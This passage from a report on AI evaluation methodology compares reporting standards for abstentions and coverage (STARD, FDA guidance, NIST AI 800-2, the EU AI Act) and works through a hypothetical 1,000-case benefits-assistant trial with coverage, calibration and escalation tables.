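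The range of thresholds alone could explain some of the gap. Kalai and colleagues' rubric told the models never to abstain at a threshold of 0%, so any abstention at 50% would look like a response to the stakes. Terven and colleagues' lowest threshold was 60%. Their model also had to reply with only a short answer or "IDK", which left it no room to estimate its chances of being right first. Larger models that can reason before answering may respond better, but these two studies don't show whether size, reasoning or the wording of the rule makes the difference. Running one model on the same questions with reasoning on and off would isolate the effect of reasoning.

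Both studies found that systems abstained too little at high thresholds. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four of Kalai and colleagues' models scored worse than a system that never answers.

A filter outside the model gives an operator far more control over the answer rate. Terven and colleagues' filter cut coverage on TriviaQA from 46% to 1% as the threshold rose, and the answers it released met the required accuracy at all six thresholds. But they had set up the filter on TriviaQA, and it was less reliable on NQ-Open. At a 75% threshold there, it released 10.5% of the answers, and 35% of those were wrong, above the 25% limit.

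## What a complete report contains

Readers need details that an accuracy figure leaves out, such as the answers the system withheld, to check whether it abstains on the right cases. A report with those details would serve supporters of all five views, because they need largely the same data even though they disagree about the headline figure.

| Data | Views that need it |
|---|---|
| Counts of right, wrong, abstained and dropped cases | All five |
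| A confidence score for each case | Whole trade-off, maximum error rate |
| Graded answers to the abstained cases | Whole trade-off |
| What happened to each escalated case | Whole system |

An evaluator could put all of this in one file with a row for each case. None of the existing rules discussed below requires the whole file, but several require parts of it.

### Rules for medical tests

STARD 2015, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist for researchers who publish studies of diagnostic tests. Under item 15 they must report "How indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled." The index test is the one being studied, and the reference standard is the best available way to find the true diagnosis.

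Researchers can comply with the item in the EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* by writing that they excluded all indeterminate results, even if they don't give the number. The explanation of the item encourages authors always to report how often indeterminate results occurred and why, along with failures to complete the test. This can matter a great deal, because some studies have reported indeterminate rates of up to 40%.

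Item 19 is more useful for calculating coverage. It requires the "Flow of participants, using a diagram". According to the EQUATOR Network's *19. Participant flow diagram*, this diagram should give the exact number of people at each stage and explain why some missed a test. Readers can then find the right denominator. Neither item covers what happened to patients after an indeterminate result.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the STARD checklist for AI. The adapted version has 40 items, 14 of them new. *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, which one research team prepared for its own study, lists the revised items as 1, 3, 7 and 25, so the rules on indeterminate results and participant flow probably carried over unchanged. The new wording of item 3, reproduced in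 *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, covers how the test fits "into an existing or new workflow". That would tell readers how abstained cases are supposed to be handled, but not whether the study handled them that way.

The most detailed provisions are older. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) is not binding, but it covers most of the ground:

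- On easy samples, it warns that "Eliminating the difficult cases produces an overly optimistic picture" of a device in actual use.
- On dropped cases, it recommends "a complete accounting of all subjects and test results", with the numbers planned, tested, analysed and omitted.
- On abstentions, it recommends giving the number of ambiguous results separately for patients with and without the disease.
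- On precision, it recommends 95% confidence intervals, and fractions such as 490/500 as well as percentages.

The FDA's list of "statistically inappropriate practices" also includes discarding equivocal results. As one alternative, it suggests calculating sensitivity and specificity twice, first counting the equivocal results as positive and then as negative. Treating the 33 ungradable patients in the IDx-DR trial this way would give a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 86.3% when they are counted as positive, and 83.2% and 89.9% when they are counted as negative. Intention-to-diagnose analysis uses the lower sensitivity and the lower specificity, 83.2% and 86.3%.

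A reader could calculate coverage from a report that follows these recommendations. However, the FDA wrote them for tests with two outcomes, and says its measures don't directly apply to tests that can return a third. It therefore doesn't recommend a risk-coverage curve, or any figure for how well doctors handled the patients without a clear result.

### Rules for AI systems

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to benchmark tests of language models. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

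The NIST draft comes closest to recommending a row for each case in Practice 3.2, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes as "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results could be enough to recover the number of abstentions, but only if the evaluator marks them as abstentions instead of listing every case as right or wrong.

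The Princeton researchers also point out that asking a system for its confidence "is absent from the current draft". An evaluator could therefore follow the draft and still have no data for a risk-coverage curve or a calibration error. They consider this a serious gap because most of the AI agents they tested couldn't tell the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, built on the NIST draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The document advises evaluators to keep full logs, report uncertainty and choose summary statistics that suit their purpose. It gives mean accuracy and worst-case statistics as examples, but not coverage. Its glossary defines a refusal as a model declining a task because of safeguards, which excludes abstentions due to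 uncertainty.

The network also notes that evaluators may adjust their prompts to reduce refusals when they want to measure the most a model can do, and asks them to document each change and its effect. Readers would then know that the published coverage came from a prompt designed to raise it and ordinary users may get more abstentions.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that will bind companies by law. Under Article 15, the accuracy of a high-risk AI system and the metrics used to measure it "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use". Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the accuracy users can expect, known circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. But neither article specifies a metric or mentions abstention, so a company could declare either the share of all cases its system gets right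 or the share of its answers that are right.

### OpenAI's system cards

A developer describes a new model's tests and risks in a system card. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives no abstention rate for SimpleQA, so readers have to work it out by subtraction.

This works only if readers know the denominators. The card describes accuracy as a share of attempted answers. If that were right, 78% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's attempts would have been wrong. The model answered 26% of all questions incorrectly, so it would have attempted 26/78, or a third, of them, but it actually attempted 48%.

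The more precise figures for o4-mini in OpenAI's gpt-oss card imply an abstention rate of 0.016, or about 69 of the 4,326 questions. OpenAI could easily add this rate to the table. Counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would be better still, because they would make the denominators clear and avoid rounding error.

### A full report on 1,000 cases

Suppose a city's housing office tries out an AI assistant that answers tenants' questions about benefits in English and Spanish. The assistant gives each answer a confidence score, withholds any answer that scores below 0.70 and passes the question to staff. Two experts write a reference answer to every question without seeing the assistant's reply. The report starts with the flow of cases:

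| Stage | Cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,060 | |
| Not eligible | 60 | 38 duplicates, 22 not about benefits |
| Eligible | 1,000 | |
| Dropped | 20 | 12 replies lost in a logging fault, 8 tenants withdrew consent |
| Answered | 780 | Confidence of 0.70 or more |
| Abstained | 200 | Confidence below 0.70 |
| Abstained and escalated | 185 | |
| Abstained, not escalated | 15 | Tenant left no contact details |

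The next table divides the eligible cases by difficulty and language. Before the trial, the office classed a question as hard if the answer depended on more than one rule.

| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Dropped | Coverage | Selective risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 60 | 200 | 20 | 78.0% | 7.7% (6.0–9.8%) |
| Easy | 600 | 516 | 20 | 60 | 4 | 89.3% | 3.7% (2.4–5.7%) |
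| Hard | 400 | 204 | 40 | 140 | 16 | 61.0% | 16.4% (12.3–21.6%) |
| English | 800 | 600 | 36 | 150 | 14 | 79.5% | 5.7% (4.1–7.7%) |
| Spanish | 200 | 120 | 24 | 50 | 6 | 72.0% | 16.7% (11.5–23.6%) |

Hard questions make up 40% of the eligible cases but 80% of the dropped ones, perhaps because the logging fault is more likely to affect long conversations. The effect is small here, since overall accuracy would be between 72% and 74% whatever the results of the dropped cases.

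The gap between the languages is much more worrying, because answers in Spanish are wrong about three times as often. But the table doesn't show whether the assistant is worse at Spanish or whether Spanish speakers ask harder questions. If all 144 answers in Spanish had been to hard questions, difficulty alone could explain the gap. The office should also publish the counts for each combination of language and difficulty.

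#### Confidence and withheld answers

The office saved the answers that the assistant withheld and graded them like the others. It can therefore report selective risk at five coverage levels, and calibration for all 980 cases that have a score.

| Confidence | Cases | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Coverage if threshold set here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 or more | 300 | 297 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 30% | 1.0% |
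| 0.90 to 0.97 | 280 | 267 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 58% | 2.8% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 200 | 156 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 78% | 7.7% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 120 | 62 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 90% | 13.1% |
| Below 0.50 | 80 | 28 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 98% | 17.3% |

The assistant's calibration error is 0.006 on the questions it answered and 0.030 on all questions. Its confidence is very reliable above the current threshold. But an operator who lowered the threshold to 0.50 would expect about 65% of the extra answers to be right, when only 52% would be.

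The assistant withheld 200 answers, of which 110 were wrong and 90 were right. That is a precision of 55%, compared with 17.3% for abstaining at random, so the assistant is much better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold.

#### Escalated cases

The office followed each escalated case for 30 days.

| Outcome with staff | Cases | Assistant's withheld answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 140 | 70 |
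| Wrong | 25 | 8 |
| Unresolved | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 185 | 84 |

Staff resolved 140 of these cases correctly, and the assistant would have got 84 right, so escalation helped 56 more tenants than it harmed. It harmed 14 tenants, who would have received a correct answer if the assistant had released its own. A full report would also give the delays, the staff hours and an estimate of how many of the assistant's 60 wrong answers staff would have got right.

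### Five headline figures from the same tables

| View | Headline figure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Every non-answer is a failure | 72.0% accuracy | 720/1,000 |
| Stated price | 54 points per 100 cases at a penalty of 3 | (720 − 3 × 60)/10 |
| Whole trade-off | Selective risk from 1.0% at 30% coverage to 17.3% at 98% | Confidence table |
| Maximum error rate | 58% coverage at a 5% limit | 16 wrong out of 580 |
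| Whole system | 86.0% of cases resolved correctly | (720 + 140)/1,000 |

For the second row, the office could also publish the scores at penalties of 0, 1 and 9, which are 72, 66 and 18. For the third row, a leaderboard that reports a single figure could use the AUGRC, which is about 0.034 over the 980 scored cases.

The fourth row has 16 wrong answers out of 580, which gives a binomial upper bound of 4.8%, just within the limit, even after dividing the 5% chance of failure among the five thresholds. At the assistant's current threshold of 0.70, the observed risk of 7.7% is already above the limit.

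A city that insisted on the 5% limit would therefore have to raise the threshold to 0.90 and send staff another 200 questions, roughly doubling their work. Whether tenants would benefit depends on how staff would do on those 200, of which the assistant got 156 (78%) right. Staff got 76% of the escalated cases right, but those were harder, so the city would have to test staff on a sample of the 200 to find out.

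If the EU's rules for high-risk systems applied to this assistant, its supplier could declare an accuracy of either 72.0% over all questions or 92.3% (720/780) by leaving out abstentions. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only the second would not learn that the assistant did not answer more than a fifth of the questions.

### The cost of full reporting

#### Labelling the abstained cases

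Withheld answers take little work to grade on a benchmark such as SimpleQA, because every question already has a reference answer. In a live trial, someone has to write the reference answers. If the housing office's experts take 15 minutes per question, the 200 abstained cases add 50 hours of work that the office could have avoided by reporting only on answered questions.

A random sample of 50 would take 12.5 hours and estimate the precision of abstentions to within about 12 percentage points. That is enough to show that the assistant beats random abstention, but not to measure its calibration in each confidence band. The FDA accepts a similar approach in medical studies, where researchers may apply an expensive reference standard to only some patients. It warns that the usual formulas then give biased results, so here each sampled case would have to count four times.

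Setting aside cases for tuning also increases the number of cases a test needs. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators use 70% to 80% of their cases to refine prompts and settings, and keep 20% to 30% for the final results. With that split, an evaluator who wanted to report results on 1,000 cases would need about 3,300 to 5,000 in total. The network adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share, so a large benchmark can set aside a much smaller share for tuning.

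#### Following up escalations

Follow-up takes staff time and delays the report. After 30 days, 35 of the housing office's cases are still unresolved, including the 15 that never reached staff. If all 35 were eventually resolved correctly, the overall share of correct resolutions would rise from 86.0% to 89.5%. The office could wait longer for a more precise figure, but by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

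Outcomes are also missing in medicine, where up to 26% of diagnostic studies do not apply the reference standard to every patient, especially when it involves an invasive procedure, according to the EQUATOR Network. A report can handle missing outcomes honestly by setting the follow-up period in advance and counting unresolved cases separately, as the housing office does.

#### Graders who disagree about abstentions

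Some replies are hard to classify. "You can probably claim, but ask the office first" gives an answer but also refers the tenant to the office. Suppose 30 of the assistant's 780 answers are like this, and the suggested answer is right in 18 and wrong in 12. The results depend on how the graders' rule classifies these replies.

| | Hedged replies count as answers | Hedged replies count as abstentions |
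|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.0% | 70.2% |
| Selective risk | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Score at a penalty of 3 | 54.0 | 55.8 |

The second rule makes the assistant look worse on accuracy and better on risk, so a supplier could pick the rule that suits its marketing. If the report gave hedged replies their own row, readers could apply either rule.

Automated grading is cheaper but adds errors. The International Network mentions searching replies for typical refusal phrases, which could easily mistake "I can't see any reason why you wouldn't qualify" for a refusal. It recommends checking automated judges against people on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. The judge that Kirichenko and colleagues used to detect abstentions matched human labels 88% of the time. At that rate, a judge would disagree with human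 labels on about 118 of the housing office's 980 replies, almost twice the number of wrong answers.

Mistakes in the reference answers especially distort calibration figures, because a system that is confident and right can be marked wrong and look overconfident. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. An evaluator with little money for checking should therefore start with the answers marked wrong that have the highest confidence, then check a random sample of those marked right so that the corrections don't all favour the system.
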